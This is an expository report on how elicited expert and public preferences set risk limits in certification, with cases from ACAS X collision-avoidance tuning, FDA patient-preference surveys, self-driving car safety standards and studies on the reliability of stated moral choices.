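Lepird first tested the method on 100 random designs with three metrics, using a program with known weights as the expert. Each test ran 100 times with up to 50 questions. Lepird measured error as the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. When the simulated expert never made a mistake, choosing questions to reduce uncertainty gave the smallest error. Random questions with the same Bayesian updating came next, followed by UTASTAR, an older method based on linear programming. The least accurate was a rule that always compared the current best design with the most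 promising alternative. That rule helps find the best design on a list, but it reveals little about how the expert would judge other designs.

Lepird then simulated an unreliable expert, which sometimes picked the worse design and often had no preference. UTASTAR did only slightly better than guessing the weights at random, while the uncertainty-reducing questions again gave the smallest error. The test was harsh because, with Lepird's settings, the simulated expert would have no preference between two randomly chosen designs more than 80% of the time. Like the simulated users in metric elicitation, both experts followed the assumed formula exactly or with random slips, which real experts may not do.

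### A trial with two metrics

The next trial varied two penalties and measured only near collisions and advisories. The designers had guessed weights of 0.990 for near collisions and 0.010 for advisories. After the program had tried 50 designs, an expert compared some of them, and the weights changed to 0.508 and 0.492.

The utility function measures each result against its own target, so the new weights do not mean that the expert considered a needless alert almost as bad as a near collision. Suppose the targets were 0.00005 near collisions and 0.4 advisories per encounter. For a design that just met both, one extra near collision would count as much as about 8,000 extra advisories under the new weights, and about 800,000 under the old ones.

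Lepird continued the search for 50 more designs with each pair of weights. The search focused too heavily on safety with the old pair, while the new pair led to designs closer to what the expert wanted. Both searches started from the same 50 designs, so the difference can reasonably be attributed to the weights, but it shows only that the method worked for one expert.

### Twelve metrics and five designs

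For the full system, the program tuned the eight most important penalties and scored each design on 12 metrics of safety and operational suitability. One evaluation took about 20 minutes on 512 computers, so the program fitted a smooth surface to the earlier results and used that surface to choose the next design to try. After several weeks, the engineers showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research project SESAR, potential vendors and pilot associations.

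These groups compared the designs and commented on them. They found metrics 1 and 2 better than expected, wanted metrics 3 and 4 improved even if 1 and 2 got worse, and also wanted metric 12 improved. Lepird gave the algorithm only the comparisons. The table gives the weights and the average results before and after.

| Metric | Weight before | Weight after | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
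| 1 | 0.0750 | 0.0540 | 2.567 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.566 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.2250 | 0.0932 | 2.227 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.228 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.1225 | 0.1472 | 0.4977 | 0.4657 |
| 4 | 0.0350 | 0.0589 | 0.4643 | 0.4274 |
| 5 | 0.1050 | 0.0771 | 0.1097 | 0.1265 |
| 6 | 0.0175 | 0.1190 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 7 | 0.0350 | 0.0385 | 0.0097 | 0.0129 |
| 8 | 0.0350 | 0.0448 | 0.0426 | 0.0295 |
| 9 | 0.1700 | 0.0371 | 0.1356 | 0.1479 |
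| 10 | 0.0300 | 0.0470 | 0.6461 | 0.6298 |
| 11 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.1264 | 0.0123 |
| 12 | 0.0500 | 0.2320 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

The weights changed in line with the comments, and metrics 3, 4 and 12, where lower is better, all improved. Metrics 1 and 2 hardly changed despite their lower weights. The programme's sponsors were satisfied with the balance.

If lower values are better for every metric, five of the seven metrics whose weights rose improved and two got worse. Metric 12 improved by only about 3% although its weight more than quadrupled, which suggests there was little room for improvement. Metric 11 improved the most although its weight had halved, which is either an unexpected result or an error caused by a misplaced decimal point.

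Lepird warns against reading too much into the table. The second search started where the first had stopped, so results should have improved anyway, and there were no resources for a control run with the old weights. The thesis also omits the metrics' names to avoid putting the "sponsor's priorities on public trial", so outsiders cannot judge whether metric 9 should have lost most of its weight.

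Five designs differ in at most four independent ways, so comparing them can determine at most four combinations of the 12 weights. The rest had to come from the designers' initial guesses. The algorithm also treated all the answers as coming from a single expert, so a disagreement between a vendor and a pilots' association would have looked like one person's inconsistency.

Lepird did not need weights for the milder traffic alerts, which only warn pilots about nearby aircraft. Simulating these alerts took so little computation that a program could map the best available trade-offs between the number of alerts and the number of "surprise" advisories, those with less than six seconds' warning. The map showed that ACAS X was doing worse than TCAS. Changing one "and" to "or" in the alert logic fixed this, and FAA experts then picked a design from the new map. In the test encounters, that design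 gave 1,056 traffic alerts and TCAS gave 1,224, with 13 surprise advisories each. Asking experts to weigh alerts against surprises under the old logic would not have revealed that both could improve.

### From the design to an approved standard

Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, confirm that the developers of ACAS X used elicited preferences to balance safety against needless alerts. The technical standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, appeared in 2018. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *The Future of Uncrewed Aerial Systems Depends on Public Trust*, the standard followed evaluations by professional pilots and hundreds of millions of simulated encounters. Development continued for three years between the thesis and the standard, so the weights in the table may not be the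 final ones.

According to Maggard's FAA slides, *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), an FAA order that took effect on 28 February 2020 lets manufacturers seek approval for equipment built to the standard, and US operating rules allow airlines to use ACAS Xa instead of TCAS. But by September 2023 the FAA had neither received an application for certification under that order nor granted one, so the approval covered only the standard and not yet any product. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, dates approval for European airspace to March 2025, but also writes that airliners have used the system for years, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA slides.

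Congress is now considering further action. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* describes a committee that would develop recommendations for requiring ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by 18 November House and Senate negotiators had agreed on key aviation safety reforms but not on the military provisions.

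The experts' preferences shaped the objective that the designers optimised. Approval of the equipment depends on other factors, such as how serious a failure would be and how carefully the manufacturer has developed the software. Maggard explains that the FAA classes a missing or incorrect advisory as "hazardous" and a false one as "major", which is less severe. This is also a judgment about misses and false alarms, but it came from regulators and the lessons of accidents, such as a 2006 collision over Brazil in which the pilots of one aircraft had not noticed that their TCAS was not working.

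Manufacturers do not need to know the experts' weights either. Stroeve points out in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the standard sets out 362 algorithms over 489 pages but does not describe the decision model or its penalties. Manufacturers receive the finished tables as data files. Equipment can therefore meet the standard exactly even though no one outside the design team can look up how many needless alerts the designers would accept to prevent one near collision.

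### Criticism of the simulations

The experts compared designs using simulated results, so an error in the simulations could have distorted both their choices and the search program's results. Stroeve argues that analysts usually handle altimeter errors incorrectly. They simulate an encounter once with perfect instruments and then add a random error to the distance by which the aircraft miss each other. But a wrong altitude can change the advisory itself, for example from "climb" to "descend", and send the aircraft on a different path.

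Stroeve put the errors inside the simulation instead. In encounters where aircraft turned but did not change their vertical speed, the estimated probability of a near collision rose by 63% for ACAS Xa and by 5.6% for TCAS. Where aircraft changed their vertical speed but did not turn, it rose by 20% for ACAS Xa and by 8% for TCAS. ACAS Xa's risk in these encounters was considerably lower to begin with, so the larger increases do not make it the more dangerous system. Stroeve suggests, but has not proved, that the designers tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that mishandled the errors. A test that shares the designers' assumptions cannot reveal a mistake in them, so approval tests should use different models from those used in design.

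Pilots' behaviour mattered far more in these simulations than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 450 feet apart vertically when one pilot ignored the advisory, but came within 100 feet when that pilot obeyed it late.

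## How can stated preferences set the level of risk a certifier accepts?

The aviation experts' preferences shaped ACAS X before any regulator ruled on the equipment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has considered preferences when ruling on a device, starting in January 2015 with an implant for obesity. US law requires the FDA to weigh a device's probable benefits against its probable risks. A trial can estimate both but cannot show how much weight loss would make up for a given risk of death, so the agency commissioned the research institute RTI to ask people with obesity.

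### Choosing between imaginary implants

In the questionnaire, the FDA's *Obesity Survey*, respondents compare pairs of imaginary devices and choose which would be better for "people like you". In the first example, a doctor places Device A in the stomach through the mouth. The patient has to give up sweets and hard-to-digest foods, and typically loses 25 pounds. Device B requires open surgery and limits the patient to a quarter of a cup of food at a time, but the patient typically loses 50 pounds. Later questions add other features, such as how long side effects last, and the features vary from one respondent to the next. The study also covered the risk of dying.

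This is a discrete choice experiment like the one on cancer screening, and it yields the same kind of weights. A limit on risk comes from dividing one weight by another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point of body weight lost adds 0.06 to a device's utility, that each death per 1,000 patients subtracts 0.30, and that each year of side effects subtracts 0.12. A device that takes off 10% of body weight without side effects then gains 0.60 before counting any deaths. The maximum acceptable risk is the number of deaths that would use up this gain:

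0.60 / 0.30 = 2 deaths per 1,000 patients.

The same weights also give the minimum acceptable benefit, which is the smallest weight loss that makes up for a given risk. For one death per 1,000 patients it is

0.30 / 0.06 = 5% of body weight.

If the device also causes a year of side effects, the maximum acceptable risk falls to (0.60 − 0.12) / 0.30 = 1.6 deaths per 1,000, and the minimum acceptable benefit rises to (0.30 + 0.12) / 0.06 = 7%. Less consistent answers shrink all the weights by the same factor, but this does not change the results, because they are ratios of weights.

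The calculation assumes that every additional death per 1,000 matters as much as the one before. In *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025) report an FDA-funded survey of 188 people in which the risk of a serious infection was 0, 1, 10 or 50 in 100. They analysed the risk both as a straight line, which makes the same kind of assumption, and as four separate levels, which avoids it. Such analyses can't reveal much about risks higher than those in the survey. In the bowel-scan survey by Boone and colleagues, the median patient accepted the highest number of false positives on offer, so the survey gives only a lower bound on what that patient would accept.

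Most devices carry several risks, and a patient who would accept either of two risks alone may refuse both together. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* gives an example from blood cancer. In exchange for two more years without a relapse and only minor limits on daily activity, patients would accept up to a 30% risk of hospitalisation if the treatment carried no risk of death, or up to an 8% risk of death if it carried no risk of hospitalisation. Either risk alone would offset the whole benefit, so patients would not accept both at those levels. If the preference weights are linear, they could accept half of each, a 15% risk of hospitalisation and a 4% risk of death. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* sets out this calculation and demonstrates it on a survey of 419 people about heart-failure devices.

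The blood cancer figures describe only the group of patients who were willing to trade benefits against risks. Another group mostly tried to keep the risk of death as low as possible, and the analysts did not calculate risk limits for that group. A certifier who reads "patients accept 8%" should therefore check which group of patients the figure describes.

### What the obesity survey found

The same caution applies to the obesity study's best-known result. To accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of body weight and keep it off for five years. RTI International's *Patient preferences considered for the first time in FDA decision* attributes this figure to "a patient", without mentioning that less tolerant patients would want to lose more for the same risk. The study turned these differences into a tool that gives FDA staff the minimum acceptable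 weight loss for a device with given risks, or the maximum acceptable risk of death for a given weight loss.

The published study analysed a sample of 540 adults, the same number given in RTI International's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*. Respondents read in the questionnaire that they were among about 450, which was the planned number. Before the survey began, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA would approach roughly 1,000 people and expected 450 to take part.

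### An approval after a failed trial

The implant was the Maestro Rechargeable System, which uses electrical pulses to block a nerve between the stomach and the brain. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. Researchers assigned 162 people to get a working implant and 77 to get a sham one, though a handful dropped out before or during surgery. The trial measured excess weight loss, the share of the weight above a body mass index (BMI) of 25 that a patient loses.

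| Goal after 12 months | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss of excess weight compared with the sham group | More than 10 points | 8.5 points (95% interval 3.1 to 13.9) |
| Patients losing at least 20% of excess weight | 55% | 52.5% |
| Patients losing at least 25% of excess weight | 45% | 38.3% |
| Serious problems due to the device, its implantation or the therapy | Under 15% | 3.7% |

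The trial met its safety target but missed all its effectiveness targets. The FDA still approved the device for adults who had failed to lose weight in a supervised programme and had a BMI of either 40 to 45, or 35 to 39.9 with a related illness.

The survey's headline figure does not obviously support that decision. The average participant had a BMI of 40.9, so excess weight made up about 39% of body weight. Patients with a working implant therefore lost about 9.5% of their body weight in a year, close to the 10% that a risk-tolerant patient would want. But the sham group lost about 6.2%, so the implant accounts for only about 3.3 points. The survey figure also assumes that the loss lasts five years, while the summary's results run to 18 months. By then, 28% of the patients with a working implant were no longer in the follow-up. Finally, the absence of deaths in a trial of 162 patients is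 compatible with a true risk of death of nearly 2%, about 180 times the risk in the survey result.

Accounts of the approval differ on how much the survey influenced it. Citeline's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device* reports that the agency relied on the survey in part. RTI International's press release goes further and describes the approval as the first to be affected by a preference study, but its later account says it is impossible to know how much weight the FDA gave the survey. The approval therefore shows that a regulator will consider such evidence, but not that the evidence changed the outcome.

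### How the FDA uses preferences now

Few approvals have followed this example. Benz, Saha and Tarver, in *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*, counted five completed marketing decisions that included patient preferences by 2020. They attribute the low number partly to uncertainty about how to design a suitable study and to a lack of standards for choosing a method. Regulators quoted in *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* say that companies in Europe seldom submit such studies and that agencies there do not consider them systematically.

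In March 2026 the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance with *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026). The old guidance mainly covered the decision to let a device onto the market once the clinical results were in. The new one covers a device's whole life, from trial design to enforcement after it goes on sale. It also extends to 510(k) clearance, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most AI-based medical devices in the United States take this route.

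The new guidance also gives more detail on method. In a training talk on the guidance, Gebben, an FDA economist, explains that companies had often asked which features to include in a survey and how to analyse the answers. Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance* lists some of the FDA's answers. A survey that omits a key benefit or risk may carry little weight, surveys should leave out features such as cost because they are irrelevant to the FDA's decisions, and analysts should generally not extrapolate beyond the levels they tested.

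According to the law firm, the guidance describes two real cases. In the first, a company wanted to offer its dialysis machine for home use with no caregiver present. It surveyed 142 patients with the threshold technique, which changes one feature of an option step by step until the person switches to the other. The patients were willing to accept the added risk in return for easier access to treatment, and the FDA cleared the new use. In the second, a survey of parents determined the main measure of effectiveness in a trial of ear tubes for children.

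In the ear-tube case, the company used preferences to set its target before the trial began. This seems the better use of a survey, because nobody can suspect the company of looking for a lower target after missing the first one, as they could with Maestro.

Submitting preference data remains voluntary, and the guidance binds neither the FDA nor companies. Gebben describes preference data as a complement to clinical and other scientific evidence. *Consideration of Benefit-Risk Approaches for Weight-Loss Devices*, a 2019 FDA discussion paper, seems to rank patient preferences below clinical evidence. Its list of factors begins with the benefits and risks measured in a clinical study and puts patient preferences in the last row, among "additional considerations".

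### Accuracy and explanations in medical AI

Researchers have also run choice experiments on medical AI, though not usually to set a limit on risk. An early one, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 1,027 Danish adults. In each of 12 questions, respondents chose one of three AI systems for hospitals or rejected all three. Whether a physician had final responsibility for the decision mattered most, with 46.8% of the total weight, followed by explainability with 27.3%, testing for discrimination with 14.8% and performance with 6.6%.

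A system that performs significantly better than a physician has an estimated utility 0.59 higher than one that performs equally well. An explanation as good as a physician could give adds 1.94 compared with no explanation. If a person with these average weights had to choose between a significantly better system with no explanation and one that matches a physician in both performance and explanation, the usual formula would give a probability of about 80% that they would choose the second.

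The survey doesn't show that Danes care little about accuracy, because a feature's importance depends on the range of levels offered, and even the worst system was as good as a physician. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have counted for more if some systems had been worse. They also described performance in words such as "significantly better", so we can't calculate from the answers how many wrong diagnoses respondents would accept in exchange for an explanation. The results are more useful for yes-or-no requirements. A certifier could require that a physician remains responsible and that the developer has tested for discrimination.

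Later research found different priorities. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies containing 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 settings, but some studies are counted more than once in that total. One Australian study accounts for four of the 17, and an American one for two. When each study is counted once, effectiveness came first in 13 of 27, cost in four, and responsibility in two, including the Danish survey. For decision-support systems, ease of use and similar features often mattered more than performance.

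Zhang and colleagues also found a mismatch between what researchers ask about and what people care about. Usability features made up 37% of the features surveyed but were the least important in 14 of the 30 settings. The range of levels may again explain part of this. In one Chinese study, the time to a diagnosis varied only from 0 to 30 minutes, while accuracy varied from 60% to 100%.

Ten of the studies expressed their results as trade-offs, eight in money and two in time. Patients in an Australian breast screening study would wait 0.7 minutes longer for each additional percentage point of accuracy. Professionals in an Australian radiotherapy study put a value of 111 minutes on preventing accuracy from falling below its current level. Such figures may help a developer decide what to improve, but a certifier setting a pass mark would need a different measure, such as the largest number of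 additional missed cancers that patients would accept in return for a faster result.

On average, the 27 studies reported 84% of the items on a standard checklist. But only 14 reported on randomisation, and only 10 said which effects their design could estimate, such as whether the value of one feature depends on the level of another. The checklist measures how completely a study describes its methods, so a high score does not mean that the methods were good. All the choices were hypothetical, and none of the studies compared them with what people later did.

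### How safe must a self-driving car be?

Researchers have asked people directly what level of risk they would tolerate from self-driving cars. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, had instead tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. He compared the death rates of activities such as flying, driving and hunting with their benefits, and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. This revealed-preference method assumes that society is content with the risks it currently bears.

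In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested the assumption that existing death rates show what risks people find acceptable. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants considered most of the current risks too high. They would accept more risk from more beneficial activities, but the level they accepted also depended on other characteristics, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily. The sample was small and far from typical, but the study gave good reason to doubt the assumption.

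Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving and human-driven cars. Respondents accepted the two equally only when self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. Half of them hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) also found, in three studies with 4,566 participants, that people want self-driving cars to be very safe. The researchers attribute this partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. People who believe this have little reason to ride in a car that is only safer than the average driver.

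The British Parliament chose a different standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The table applies each standard to an imaginary country where human drivers have 100 serious crashes per billion miles.

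| Standard | Serious crashes allowed per billion miles |
|---|---|
| As safe as the average human driver | 100 |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver (UK Act) | Fewer than 100, with no number in the Act |
| Tolerable, according to Liu, Yang and Xu's survey | 20 to 25 |
| What half of their respondents hoped for | About 1 |

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its safety standard by reference to careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers are safer than the average, which includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers, but the Act doesn't specify by how much, so its safety principles have to make the standard usable. In June 2025 the Department for Transport called for evidence on what the principles should contain, and it planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. The Act also requires the government to consult organisations that represent industry,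 road users and road safety, so public preferences can influence the principles, but a survey result such as "five times as safe" has no legal force.

It would also be a poor legal standard. A car with 50 serious crashes per billion miles would fail it, and people would keep driving themselves, with 100 serious crashes over the same distance. Kalra and Groves (2017) simulated this choice in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study. In most of their scenarios, allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The respondents may well not have considered this, because a question about tolerable crash rates does not mention the crashes that happen during the wait. A choice experiment could include those crashes as a feature, just as the obesity survey showed people the weight loss along with the risk.

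A regulator could still justify requiring more than a small improvement, because early estimates of a car's safety are uncertain and a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars at once. These arguments don't rely on people's high opinion of their own driving.

### One limit for everyone, or informed choice

People differ in how much risk they will accept, so a certifier with good survey data still has to decide whose answers to use. One option is to set a single limit for the whole population. Another is to approve a product for a subgroup. According to an agency blog post quoted by JD Supra, the FDA may do this for a device if the evidence indicates that well-informed patients in the subgroup would value the device's benefits more than its risks. The agency may then require a label that defines the subgroup.

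Suppose an implant reduces body weight by 12% and carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. A risk-tolerant patient would accept that risk for a weight loss of at least 10%, while a cautious patient would want 20%. A limit based on the cautious patient's preference would deny the implant to the risk-tolerant patient, who would be glad to have it. Approval with a clear label lets each patient decide, and neither patient's choice puts the other at risk. The dialysis patients were in a similar position, because the added risk of treating themselves alone would fall on them.

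The argument depends on patients understanding the risk and being free to refuse it. A label does not guarantee either, and American doctors may legally use an approved device on patients outside the labelled group. The argument is also weaker for much of medical AI, because patients rarely choose the software. A clinic that buys RetCAD instead of IDx-DR uses it on every patient it screens, including those who would accept more false alarms to avoid a missed case. Unless the clinic offers both, a minimum standard has to protect patients who cannot choose.

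A self-driving car puts other road users at risk, and they have no say in it. A passenger might accept a higher risk of a crash in return for a cheap ride or an hour of sleep, but a cyclist in front of the car gets neither. In the formula for maximum acceptable risk, the cyclist's benefit is zero, so the risk she would accept is also zero. Labelling the car with its risk would not help her, because she cannot choose to avoid it.

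A workable standard is whether the cyclist is safer with the self-driving car than with the traffic it replaces. A limit of zero risk is less workable because it would rule out human drivers as well. The comparison has to treat people outside the car separately. Suppose that human drivers have 100 serious crashes per billion miles, 70 of which injure only people in cars and 30 of which injure pedestrians or cyclists. A self-driving car that has 20 of the first kind and 40 of the second would reduce the total by 40%, which would give passengers good reason to choose it, but pedestrians and cyclists would suffer a third more crashes.

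Passengers' consent, however well informed, cannot justify an increase in the risk that self-driving cars pose to pedestrians and cyclists. A survey meant to help set the risk limit should therefore also ask people to answer as pedestrians and cyclists, tell them how the cars would benefit them in that role, and report these answers separately from those of people who want to ride in the cars.

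## Do people's stated answers show what they want?

A certifier who takes a risk limit from a survey assumes that people would answer much the same way if they were offered other options, were asked a week later or faced real consequences for their answers. Experiments show that none of these assumptions holds completely. The resulting errors are small for some questions but reverse the answer for others.

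### Leaving out an option

The Moral Machine is an online game about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. The player sees what would happen if the car stayed on course and if it swerved, then clicks on the preferable outcome. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. The accidents differed in nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Since each accident mixed several factors, the researchers estimated how much each one changed the probability that players would spare a group, averaged over all the others.

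Players most strongly favoured saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, so when choosing between the two they saved the young about three times out of four. They also had weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of high status. The strength of these preferences differed between groups of countries, but their direction stayed the same when players were divided by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion.

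The Moral Machine game did not let people answer that a car should ignore a trait such as age. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested the effect of adding that option in a survey of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which of two groups a car should save, and 87.7% of them chose women over men, in line with the Moral Machine's results. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups' lives equally, and 97.9% of them gave that answer for women and men.

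In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the first two options mention killing and the third does not. It would be just as accurate to describe equal treatment as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and it lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. With that wording, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status, but 53.1% wanted them to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

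Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who had adjusted a slider for each factor after the game, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common position for sex, fitness and status, even though players' clicks had favoured people of high status. It was not the most common position for age, whereas about 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study had wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

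Both methods therefore indicate that most people do not want cars to consider sex or status. A certifier relying on the forced choices alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both. The methods give different results for age. A government-appointed ethics commission in Germany has said that cars should not distinguish between people by age or any other personal feature, whatever the public prefers.

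### The same question ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and of their features changed to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, these six pairs appeared twice per session, and 52 people answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

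In one pair, for example, one patient would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. The other would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited seven years. On this pair and two others that divided the participants, people contradicted their more usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. On the three easy pairs, they did so less than 1% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would contradict their more usual choice about 41% of the time, so the participants were far from answering at random. But only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

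Haste does not seem to explain the changes, because on the three divisive pairs people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain them either. The best predictor was how close the two patients were by the person's own estimated weights. This is a problem for metric elicitation, because its search for a doctor's weights moves towards pairs that she finds almost equally good. A wrong answer to a near tie does little harm to the estimated weights, but it can still decide which patient gets a kidney or which product passes.

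Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. When a computer answered by a fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Changes in people's judgment can therefore account for about nine of the roughly 20 percentage points of disagreement between models of the same person.

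The participants were Americans recruited online who had no stake in the outcome. Doctors or kidney patients might be steadier.

### Choices without consequences

Nobody in these studies had to live with the result, and people can behave differently when they think they will. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that a machine was about to give five mice a painful shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. Of those who believed the situation was real, 84% pressed the button. Of a separate group who only imagined it, 66% said that they would. (No mouse received a shock.)

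People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared hypothetical and actual payments across 28 studies and found a median ratio of 1.35. The ratio varied widely between studies, so a certifier can't correct for the bias by dividing every answer by 1.35.

The most relevant evidence comes from health, where Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled the few studies that had compared the predictions of choice experiments with what people later did. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of the people who took up a treatment or service, but only 34% of those who turned it down. If that pattern is general, choice experiments will tend to overstate how readily people accept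 a product. Respondents in the obesity-device survey also risked nothing by saying they would accept an implant.

### Rules of thumb

Even steady and sincere answers can mislead if the researcher fits the wrong kind of formula to them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to talk through their reasoning about who should get a kidney. Kitch and Shah cited these interviews when discussing thresholds.

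Some participants cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had been told that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others ignored small differences, or weighed one feature differently depending on another, for example by counting child dependents only if the patient was young. When a choice was hard, some gave each patient points and added them up, while others chose based on a single feature.

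Suppose a person gives a patient 10 points for having dependents, whether one or two. A straight line fitted to equal numbers of patients with zero, one and two dependents adds 5 points for each dependent. It undervalues the first dependent by half and gives 5 points for the second, which the person considers irrelevant.

Most participants said that assigning weights to features came closest to what they did, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much. The ten people who judged cancer tests for Hiranandani had the same difficulty. Other evidence suggests that people do weigh features against each other. In *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014) compared a discrete choice experiment with another survey method by listening to 24 adults reason aloud about health-care priorities. They found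 clear signs of this weighing in the discrete choice experiment.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a model that allows for both. It first converts each feature into points using a curve learned from the person's answers, and then adds up the points:

P(A over B) = σ( [h₁(a₁) + … + hₙ(aₙ)] − [h₁(b₁) + … + hₙ(bₙ)] )

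Here a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ are the features of patients A and B, each h is the curve for one feature, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability. If every curve is a straight line and σ is the logistic function, this is the usual weighted-sum model. A curve can also jump at a threshold or flatten out, and in one version its shape can depend on another feature. In the model fitted to one participant's answers, extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents.

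On Boerstler and colleagues' data, Cousins and colleagues' new model predicted 90% of answers in both studies. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, predicted 90% and 89%. Accuracy on real answers therefore can't show which model correctly describes how people reason. The new model did better on simulated people who followed rules of thumb, with 89% accuracy against 85%. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people recognise the curves the model learned as their own reasoning.

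### Two methods, the same people

If people's preferences had fixed weights, two sound methods should find the same ones. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) tried two methods on 459 Dutch adults with diabetes. In the choice experiment, participants chose between glucose monitors. In swing weighting, they ranked seven improvements, such as cutting the monthly cost from €250 to €25. The top-ranked improvement automatically received 100 points, and participants gave each of the others between 0 and 100.

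The table shows each feature's share of the total weight. The choice-experiment shares follow from the published estimates.

| Feature | Choice experiment | Swing weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | 53% | 17% |
| Precision | 15% | 16% |
| Skin irritation | 11% | 12% |
| Finger pricks per day | 9% | 15% |
| Effort | 5% | 13% |
| Alarms | 4% | 12% |
| Type of glucose information | 4% | 14% |

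The most important feature counted 14.9 times as much as the least important one in the choice experiment, but only 1.4 times as much in swing weighting. With the choice-experiment weights, a monitor that is the cheapest but worst on everything else would beat one that is the most expensive but best on everything else by 53 to 47. With the swing weights, it would lose by 17 to 83.

Whichello and colleagues prefer the choice experiment, partly because participants found it easier to understand, rating it 4.7 out of 6 against 3.9 for swing weighting. They also point out that in their version of swing weighting, giving points to one feature did not leave fewer for the others. More than 55% of participants gave at least two features the same number of points. These are reasonable grounds to distrust the nearly equal weights, but they do not show that 53% is the right figure for cost, and nobody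 observed which monitors the participants went on to buy.

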